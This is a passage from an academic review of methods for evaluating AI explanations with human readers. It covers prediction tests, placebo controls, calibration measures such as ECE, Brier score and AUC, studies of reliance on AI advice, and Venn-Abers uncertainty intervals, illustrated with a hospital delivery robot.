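Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out three levels of evaluation that differ in how closely the test resembles real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended readers do their actual work with the system. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives an example in which doctors make diagnoses with the system's help and the tester compares their results with a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but on a simpler task. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal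 measure instead of people. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes formal measures as most useful while a method is still in development, or where experiments on people raise ethical concerns.

Even in a realistic setting, researchers have to decide what to measure. A study in a working hospital that only asks nurses for their opinion of an explanation doesn't test whether they understand it.

### Measures of the text alone

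Text measures cost little and need no volunteers. A program can count the words in 10,000 explanations in seconds, and a language model can score them for clarity overnight. These measures are useful for catching obvious faults, such as a software update that doubles the length of every message. Complexity does affect readers. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which Lage and colleagues varied the length and complexity of explanations and recorded people's speed, accuracy and satisfaction. People were less satisfied with the more complex explanations.

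A word count can't distinguish "I turned back because the lift was out of order" from "I turned back because my program selected the return route". Both have ten words, but the second gives the nurse no information she couldn't see for herself. A language model would probably score the first higher, but that score wouldn't show whether a nurse in her first week can use the sentence. Someone would have to check such scores against real nurses before relying on them.

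### Ratings and the satisfaction scale

Readers know better than anyone else whether an explanation annoyed them or left them with questions, and they can say so in a minute. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, published an explanation satisfaction scale for collecting such judgments. (A journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), followed.) Readers mark from 1 to 5 how far they agree with eight statements about the explanation:

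1. From it, they understand how the system works.
2. It is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells them how to use the system.
6. It is useful to their goals.
7. It shows them how accurate the system is.
8. It lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. No item on their scale has a right answer, so a reader who has completely misunderstood the robot can still give the explanation 40 out of 40. The scale also can't show whether the explanation is true, because the item on accuracy is about the system. An early draft included an item on irrelevant details, but Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many of the 35 reviewers found it confusing.

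Responses to the items are consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. There is less evidence that the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control and scored the good ones higher, but the difference was only marginally significant. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so the result doesn't show which of these faults the volunteers noticed.

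More rating questions may not add much information. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), average ratings of completeness, consistency, trust and other qualities mostly rose and fell together across 30 scenarios. Readers can sometimes tell such qualities apart, though. In *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024), Fahland, Fournier and colleagues gave a language model more information about a business process before it wrote its explanations, and users then rated the explanations as more faithful but less interpretable. Both studies measured how the explanations seemed to users, who could not inspect the model.

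### The prediction test

A person who understands why a system behaves as it does should be able to predict what it will do next. In a forward test, the reader sees a new case and predicts the system's output. In a counterfactual test, the reader sees an old case with its output and explanation, and predicts what the system would do after a stated change. For example, a nurse who has read that the robot turned back because of the broken lift might be asked to predict what it will do tomorrow with a different load and a working lift (forward), or what it would have done today if the lift had worked (counterfactual). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual test to compare different kinds of explanation of language models' behavior.

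Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests of this type, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned them into a controlled experiment. They used two classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

1. Readers studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
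2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, readers saw up to 32 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its output for an altered version of each. They then repeated the predictions with explanations of the original outputs. In one case, the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the model classified both as positive. Readers got three of six predictions right before seeing an explanation from LIME or another method, and five of six right afterwards.

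If a test is carelessly designed, readers can score well without understanding the explanations. Some explanations state the model's output, so a reader who has to predict the explained case can copy it. Hase and Bansal found that three earlier studies tested readers on explained cases, and in the forward test they kept explained cases and test cases apart. The film classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a reader who ignored the explanations and judged each review correctly would predict its output about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong, which cuts that strategy's score to 50%. For the altered cases, they gave each change an even chance of leaving the output the same. They also made readers answer every question, because letting them skip would favour explanations that apply to very few cases.

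Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from computer science and statistics students and tested five explanation methods. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 71%. A method that points to a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by about 10 points, from 63%. No other method had a clear effect, and the margins of error were mostly around nine or ten points. The two successes need some caution because the study reports 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce one success on average.

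Readers' ratings did not show which explanations helped them. Readers rated each explanation on a seven-point scale for the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" A composite of several methods received some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve readers' predictions. For film reviews, the estimated difference in correct predictions between explanations rated 5 and those rated 4 ranged from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points.

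### No explanation, and an empty one

Both forms of the test need a group that gets everything except the explanation. In the forward test, this group sees the same examples and outputs as the others, and in the counterfactual test, it sees the same original case, output and change. Without this group, the tester can't tell how much readers could have worked out from the examples. Hase and Bansal had each person make predictions before and after seeing explanations. This provides the comparison, but people may also have learned from seeing the material a second time.

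Another group should get a placebo, a text of equal length that looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. This controls for the effect of simply having something to read. The robot's ten-word sentence about its program is an example. The idea comes from Langer and colleagues, psychologists who found in 1978 that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran the comparison with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for someone to start drawing a US state pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer after choosing. A third of them also received a real explanation, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", and a third received a placebo, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". Everyone then did ten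 more cases without explanations.

The average error in those cases was 2.52 years with real explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with neither. Real explanations clearly beat placebos but did not significantly beat no explanation on this measure. However, people who read real explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than either other group. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent for real and placebo explanations. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar result from Eiband and colleagues, who found little difference in trust between real and placebo explanations.

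Shymanski and colleagues didn't closely match the lengths of the placebo and real explanations. For one married couple, the placebo has 33 words and the real explanation has 19. They also tested whether people had learned to choose pension ages, which is slightly different from testing whether people can predict an AI system, although the right answers came from a calculator that served as the model.

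### What each measure would conclude

Suppose a tester gives the robot's real explanation to one group of nurses, the ten-word placebo to another and no explanation to a third. Each nurse rates her own understanding and then predicts whether the robot will go up or turn back in a new case. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation | Conclusion from this measure alone |
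|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 0 | 10 | 10 | The placebo is as good as the real explanation |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | Any explanation helps, and its content hardly matters |
| Correct predictions | 55% | 56% | 70% | The real explanation helps and the placebo doesn't |

If the tester collected only ratings and left out the placebo, the real explanation would appear to raise understanding by 1.2 points. The placebo, which contains no information, raised ratings by 1.0 point. When readers make predictions, the real explanation raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points over no explanation, and 14 of those points depend on its content. A tester who collected only predictions would judge the explanation correctly but miss that readers given the placebo rated their understanding at 4.2, even though their predictions were only slightly more accurate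 than chance.

If each percentage comes from 100 nurses who make one prediction each, the 14-point advantage over the placebo has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The one-point difference between the placebo and no explanation has a margin of about 14 points, which is far too wide to show that the placebo had no effect. Shymanski and colleagues addressed this problem by testing for equivalence, meaning whether the difference was small enough to ignore. They set the limit at half a year of error, and the difference between the placebo and no-explanation groups fell within it. Unlike in the invented study, their placebos didn't significantly raise people's satisfaction with the practice session compared with no explanation.

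### Finding the fault

Readers often want an explanation because something has gone wrong, so a third task asks them to find the cause. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 people who weren't AI experts. The participants watched videos of an agent trying to make coffee from fictional recipes in a simple Minecraft-like game. Before each of four runs, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object in the game world, and the agent failed or wasted effort.

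All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to choose the right action. The other 33 got no generated pictures. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

People given explanations found the cause of the fault in 64.86% of cases, compared with 26.52% for people without them. They did best when an essential object was in the wrong place, which 86% of them identified, compared with 33% of those without explanations. When a missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, only 27% found the cause with explanations, and 3% without. People given explanations also reported more satisfaction and trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

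These are large differences, but the study had no placebo. The group given explanations received extra pictures, and a participant could spot the missing object by comparing the expected scene with the actual one, without learning much about how the agent chooses its actions. Singh and colleagues had also deliberately trained the agent so narrowly that any change would disrupt its performance. A more capable agent might fail for reasons that are harder to show in a picture. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions a version of the task that is easier to run, which asks people to give reasons why a system might fail.

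A reader who can predict a system may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two features of the apartment or all eight. Some people could see how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

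In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight features and their weights were worst, behind those who saw no formula. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see a formula, even the short one, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

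Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In their fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Tests of explanations for maintenance staff should therefore include a fault-finding task, even if readers have already passed a prediction test.

### The illusion of understanding

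People tend to think they understand how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts this finding by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who called it the illusion of explanatory depth. It also describes a later study in which Chromik and colleagues found something similar with AI. After reading explanations, users felt they understood a model but predicted its decisions poorly. Shymanski and colleagues add that these users rated their own understanding lower after the test.

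A tester can check for the illusion by asking readers for the same rating before and after the prediction test. A drop suggests that readers had overestimated their understanding, though a difficult test could also discourage readers who understood the explanation well. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that readers state their confidence in each prediction and give a reason for it. The reasons take time to analyse, but they can show when a correct prediction rests on a mistaken idea of the system.

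Self-assessment can be accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people best understood the stated content of the explanations they called easy to understand. The danger in the title is that people read too much into what an explanation leaves unspecified. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) also warns against unwarranted generalisations about what remains unknown. For example, a nurse may correctly understand that the lift was broken but wrongly conclude that the robot can't use the other one. A test can catch this by including questions that the explanation doesn't answer, where the right response is "can't tell".

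After the test in the pension study, people who had made smaller errors agreed more strongly that the practice had prepared them well. But they had seen their errors and bonuses before they answered, so their ratings may partly reflect their results. How much they liked the AI agent was not significantly related to their errors.

### Expert and lay readers

A result from one kind of reader may not hold for another. Hase and Bansal chose students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations used ideas such as conditional probability. Even if LIME helped them, it might not help a nurse. The 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) were also students, and 18 of them gave their familiarity with language models the highest rating on the scale.

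A study should record readers' expertise in both AI and the subject, because the two are different. A doctor who knows nothing about machine learning may see at once a medical error that an engineer who understands the model misses. Sperrle and colleagues reviewed 21 comparative studies published from 2015 to 2019. Only eight measured expertise, and seven of those were from 2019.

Research cited by Shymanski and colleagues suggests that experts' ratings may be more informative, and the illusion of understanding in Chromik's study was strongest among people who didn't know the subject. But *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that experts tend to be more confident in their judgments than non-experts and may use different strategies when working with AI. An average over both groups could hide the fact that an explanation helps one and confuses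 the other, so the tester should report their results separately, including when readers rate the comprehensibility of BDI explanations.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Because recruiting readers is slow, some researchers have a language model read the explanation and make the predictions instead. *ConSim* (2025) does this with small and mid-sized commercial models. It presents them as an approximation that allows much larger experiments and can justify later human studies, and cites evidence that the conclusions tend to agree with those of human studies. An earlier variant, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), trained algorithms to do the reader's task and checked their results against human ones, including Hase and Bansal's.

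Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated users of AI agents with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, calls the simulations "unreliable proxies" in its title. Neither study tested explanations, and models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do better. But *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that a claim about people requires evidence that the model's answers match theirs. Simulated answers also vary with the prompt's persona and wording, the order of the options and the response format.

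A language model is most useful before the human study. If it can't predict what the robot will do from a draft explanation, the draft probably lacks something. If it answers almost every test question correctly without an explanation, the questions may be too easy. Its success with an explanation is weaker evidence that the explanation would work for a new nurse, because its training may cover far more about robots and hospitals than she knows. It also can't show whether the explanation gives her a false feeling of understanding.

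Before using the model in place of readers, the tester should run part of the study with both and check that the three conditions (no explanation, placebo and real explanation) rank in the same order for both, with similar gaps between scores. A model that scores 90% without an explanation can gain at most ten points from one, so it couldn't reproduce the nurses' 15-point gain in the invented example.

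## Testing whether confidence is calibrated

Suppose the delivery robot's screen shows "The lift is out of order (90% sure)." The 90% is the system's stated confidence. The nurse who reads the message has her own confidence in it. She may think it almost certainly right or no better than a guess. She then either acts on the message, by going down to fetch the medicine, or ignores it and waits. Researchers use "calibration" for all three, but each needs its own test, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse.

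All these tests need a record of which outputs were right. For the robot, the lift's controller can supply it. The experiments below measured confidence in the system's output, such as a diagnosis or a quiz answer, rather than in the explanation.

### The confidence the system states

The tester collects outputs with the confidence attached to each and groups those with similar confidence. In each group, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of outputs that were right. The average of these differences, with larger groups counting for more, is the expected calibration error (ECE):

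ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total number of outputs. Suppose a system gives 60 outputs at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 outputs at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 70%, which is 20 points below the stated confidence. In the second group it is 60%, which matches the stated confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

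The ECE depends on how the tester groups the outputs. Suppose that 36 of the 40 less confident outputs had been right. The system would then be overconfident by 20 points in one group and underconfident by 30 in the other, for an ECE of 0.24. But a tester who put all 100 outputs in a single group would compare an average confidence of 78% with an accuracy of 78% and report no error. Chance, on the other hand, tends to raise the ECE. With groups of 60 and 40, even a perfectly calibrated system would get an ECE of about 0.04 on average, so small values are weak evidence of miscalibration.

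A system can also reach an ECE of zero without telling anyone anything useful. In the first example, 66 of the 100 outputs were right. If the system had attached "66% sure" to every one, its ECE would be zero, and nobody could use the number to pick out the wrong outputs. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

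(42 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.246

This system scores barely better than the 0.25 it would get with a constant confidence of 50%. Replacing its 90% ratings with 70% would improve its score to 0.222 and reduce its ECE to zero. A constant confidence of 66% would score 0.224, almost as good. Most of the possible improvement comes from correcting the overconfidence, because the two groups differ by only ten points in accuracy.

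A third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), depends only on how outputs rank by confidence, not on the confidence levels themselves. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The system in the example gets 0.55.

Many explanations contain no number. If the system writes "probably", the tester can still check how often those outputs are right, but must ask readers what probability the word suggests to them. With language models, researchers often use the probability the model assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that these internal probabilities are more accurate than the confidence a model states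 when asked. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a study in which both the four language models and the human participants tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results.

### The confidence the reader ends up with

To measure readers' confidence, the tester shows them an output with its explanation, hides any internal probability, and asks how likely the output is to be right. The tester then applies the same formulas to the readers' estimates. Steyvers and colleagues did this with 301 people in the United States in a 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study. Each person judged answers to 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

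The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in the answers and the model's own. Steyvers and colleagues assess it by comparing the two calibration errors. They call the corresponding difference in AUC the discrimination gap.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers with default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
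| ECE, readers with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers with default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With GPT-3.5's default explanations, readers' calibration error was 0.16 higher than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the answers were right. Readers were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them fairly well.

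The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions, compared with 85% of the larger sample. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident here but might not be overconfident in ordinary use. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, because being too confident by the same amount about every answer doesn't change the AUC.

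In a second experiment, each answer came with one of nine explanations, which varied in length and expressed confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest.

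The wording had a strong effect too. Readers were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They reused their existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit, for example where GPT-3.5 had an internal confidence of 65% or less and the explanation began with "I am not sure". As the table shows, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models. For GPT-4o mini, readers had a lower calibration error than the model, which tended to be underconfident.

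They chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the results look better than they should. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203, still lower than 0.264.

Better calibration here does not show that the explanations were reliable. To get explanations that expressed doubt, the researchers told the model to write why it was unsure, whatever its internal confidence. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had the right answer, velocity. When told to be unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by supporting a different answer. A system built this way could express a well-founded level of doubt but give readers invented reasons for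 it.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence might not improve people's decisions either. In the multiple-choice experiments, it didn't make people more accurate when they answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

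### Whether readers accept the right outputs

Decisions are easier to observe than confidence, since the tester only has to record whether the reader accepted each output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured such decisions. They define appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

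Suppose a system produces 70 right outputs and 30 wrong ones. One group of readers sees only the outputs, and a comparable group also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 70 | 56 (80%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 30 | 12 (40%) | 21 (70%) |
| All outputs accepted, of 100 | 68 | 84 |
| Difference between the two acceptance rates | 40 points | 20 points |
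| Correct decisions, of 100 | 74 | 72 |

The explanations made readers more willing to accept outputs, whether right or wrong. Under-reliance fell from 20% to 10%, but over-reliance rose from 40% to 70%, and readers became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The number of correct decisions (right outputs accepted plus wrong outputs rejected) hardly changed.

That last number depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If 95 of the 100 outputs were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, correct decisions would rise from 79 to 87. A tester who looked only at the total would conclude that the explanations helped people judge the system, even though they had led people to judge it less. More acceptance may well be worthwhile in that setting, unless accepting the five wrong outputs could kill patients. The tester should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong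 outputs separately.

Agreement with the system counts as acceptance only if the reader relied on it. A nurse who has just walked past the broken lift would agree with the robot's message anyway. To exclude such cases, the tester asks for the reader's own decision first, then shows the system's output and asks again. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases in which the first decision differed from the AI's recommendation, and calculates how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. For studies that didn't collect first decisions, the paper estimates them from a control group that worked without AI. However, asking for a first decision can affect the second, because people may defend an answer they have committed to.

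### Why a trust questionnaire would report success

A tester who gave both groups in the example a trust questionnaire would probably conclude that the explanations had worked. In these questionnaires, people say how dependable the system seems or whether they would be happy to use it again. Readers who accepted 84 outputs are likely to give higher ratings than readers who accepted 68. The explanations led to seven more right acceptances and nine more wrong ones, and both would raise the ratings because the questionnaire doesn't record which outputs each reader accepted.

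Raees and Papangelis describe trust as an attitude towards the system as a whole and reliance as behaviour in particular cases. The two can differ, for instance when someone has to use a system they don't trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Self-reported reliance was also higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among people who made more use of the underlying evidence, so those who checked most carefully might appear the least satisfied. The same limits apply to the trust ratings in user studies of BDI explanations.

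### Experiments with explanations in prose

The concern that explanations make people accept AI advice indiscriminately predates today's language models. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that showing people a model's confidence helped them adjust their trust from case to case, while explanations of individual predictions had no clear effect. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The question since then has been whether fluent prose reduces this problem or makes it worse.

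Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, asked people to identify dog breeds in photographs with the help of an image classifier. Everyone saw some predictions with only a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced the classifier, and others with a heat map and a narrative written by GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but didn't make them more accurate overall. People were more likely to accept wrong predictions that came with a narrative. Since every prediction had a heat map, the comparison shows the effect of adding a narrative, but not whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

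Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did include a prediction without an explanation. (*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under another title.) They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether the skin mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some people saw only its prediction and a confidence score, while others also got a heat map, a set of similar pictures or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

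When the AI was right, the bare prediction raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and the prose explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, the bare prediction lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and the prose explanation lowered it by 21.1. Overall, prose raised accuracy more, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8, because the AI was right five times out of six. If those effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, prose would do worse than a bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Wrong bare predictions lowered people's accuracy even though they came with a confidence score.

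Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, perhaps partly because it was already low. Their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time. Medical students provide better evidence that expertise matters, because their accuracy on the same task depended more on whether the AI was right than the doctors' did.

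The doctors were no more accurate with the prose explanations than with the bare predictions, but their confidence became more strongly correlated with their accuracy (0.494, compared with 0.084 when they worked without AI). Xu and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but a correlation is closer to AUC than to ECE, since a doctor who is always 30 points too confident could have a perfect correlation.

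The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with a brief description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right more often than every other group, by 12.2 percentage points over those who worked alone, 7.2 over those given little or no explanation, and 9.7 over those given five diagnoses.

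Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to more selective reliance. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 80.0% with the list. But the group with little or no explanation followed such diagnoses in 30.6% of cases. So the list made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice, and the reasoning didn't visibly help them reject it.

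Part of the 7.2-point advantage may also come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after a statistical correction for this. It didn't appear when Spitzer and colleagues included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but this excluded the cases where the AI made the most difference. They also counted a radiologist as following the AI whenever the two diagnoses matched, so the figures include diagnoses that radiologists would have reached alone. The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, which is another reason not to use ratings in place of decisions.

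Showing people more detail about how a system reached its output can mislead them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some also saw the AI's separate assessments based on each source. When the two assessments agreed, these people followed the advice more often. But the experiment was designed so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions.

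Written explanations in the same experiment did make decisions more accurate. Mishra and colleagues say the explanations made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was right, which usually helped because the advice was right three times out of four. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

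These experiments suggest that prose explanations tend to increase acceptance, and that whether they also improve judgment depends on whether the reader can check them. Mishra and colleagues point to research in which the ability to independently verify a claim predicted reliance better than the explanation did. A doctor can check an explanation against the scan, but most people looking at a photograph of a mole don't know what an irregular border should look like. Nearly all the earlier evidence concerns people without such expertise, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

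### Explanations with uncertainty intervals

Another approach is to state the uncertainty in the explanation, so readers don't have to infer it from the tone. Calibrated Explanations, a method by Löfström and colleagues, does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes an explanation as a calibrated prediction with an interval around it, and a list of the features behind the prediction, each with a weight and its own interval. For the hospital lift, it might give a 73% chance of a fault, with an interval from 70% to 80%, and list the three breakdowns this month as raising that chance by 12 points, with an interval from 5 to 20.

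The intervals around predictions come from a procedure called Venn-Abers. It uses isotonic regression, which converts a model's raw scores into probabilities by fitting a curve that never goes down as the score rises. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the procedure works like this:

1. Set aside some cases with known outcomes that the model didn't see in training.
2. Add the new case to them as if its outcome were "no", fit the curve, and read off the new case's probability.
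3. Do the same as if its outcome were "yes".
4. Report the two probabilities as the ends of the interval.

If pretending that the lift works gives 70% and pretending that it has failed gives 80%, the interval is 70% to 80%. A standard formula, upper / (1 − lower + upper), reduces this to one number, here 0.80 / (1 − 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73. When there are few set-aside cases, one pretended outcome can move the curve a long way, so the interval is wide.

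*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the guarantee that one end of the interval is a calibrated prediction. That is the end the procedure computed with the true outcome, and nobody knows in advance which one it is. The guarantee applies to many cases taken together, so it doesn't mean that this lift's chance of failure today lies between 70% and 80%.

It also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the set-aside cases, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter. If the hospital replaces the lift's motor, the old records no longer qualify. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026), which predicts when drivers will change lane, acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to its data and uses the interval's width only as a sign of how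 uncertain the prediction is. Even when the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, which *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls marginal, so the predictions could still be too high at night and too low during the day.

The weights are less well supported than the predictions. Calibrated Explanations calculates a weight by changing the value of one feature and measuring how much the calibrated prediction moves. The altered case is artificial and may combine values that never occur together, so there is no reason to think it is exchangeable with real ones. A narrow interval around the 12 points therefore doesn't guarantee that breakdowns have that effect on the model's predictions in real cases, let alone on the lift.

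None of this guarantees that a nurse will use the interval well. She might take 70% to 80% as a sign that the system has no answer, or find it more scientific than a plain "out of order" and stop checking. To find out, the tester would have to show some nurses the interval and others only the 73%, and compare how often each group accepts right and wrong predictions.

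## Building an explanation from beliefs, desires and intentions

The delivery robot's message, "I turned back because the lift was out of order," gives a belief as the reason for an action. If the robot runs on BDI software, a second program can find that belief in the robot's log and put it into words. This second program needs a rule for deciding which log entries count as reasons, and the most detailed method takes its rule from psychology.

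### What people accept as a reason

People explain what someone did on purpose differently from what happened to them. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, compare two statements about a student called Anne: she studied all night because she wanted to do well, and she was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well. Wanting to do well was her reason for studying, because she chose to study with that wish in mind, but it was only a cause of her nervousness, which she didn't choose. Reasons lead to actions through a simple pattern of thought. For example, someone wants to get in better shape, believes that running will achieve this, and so intends to run.

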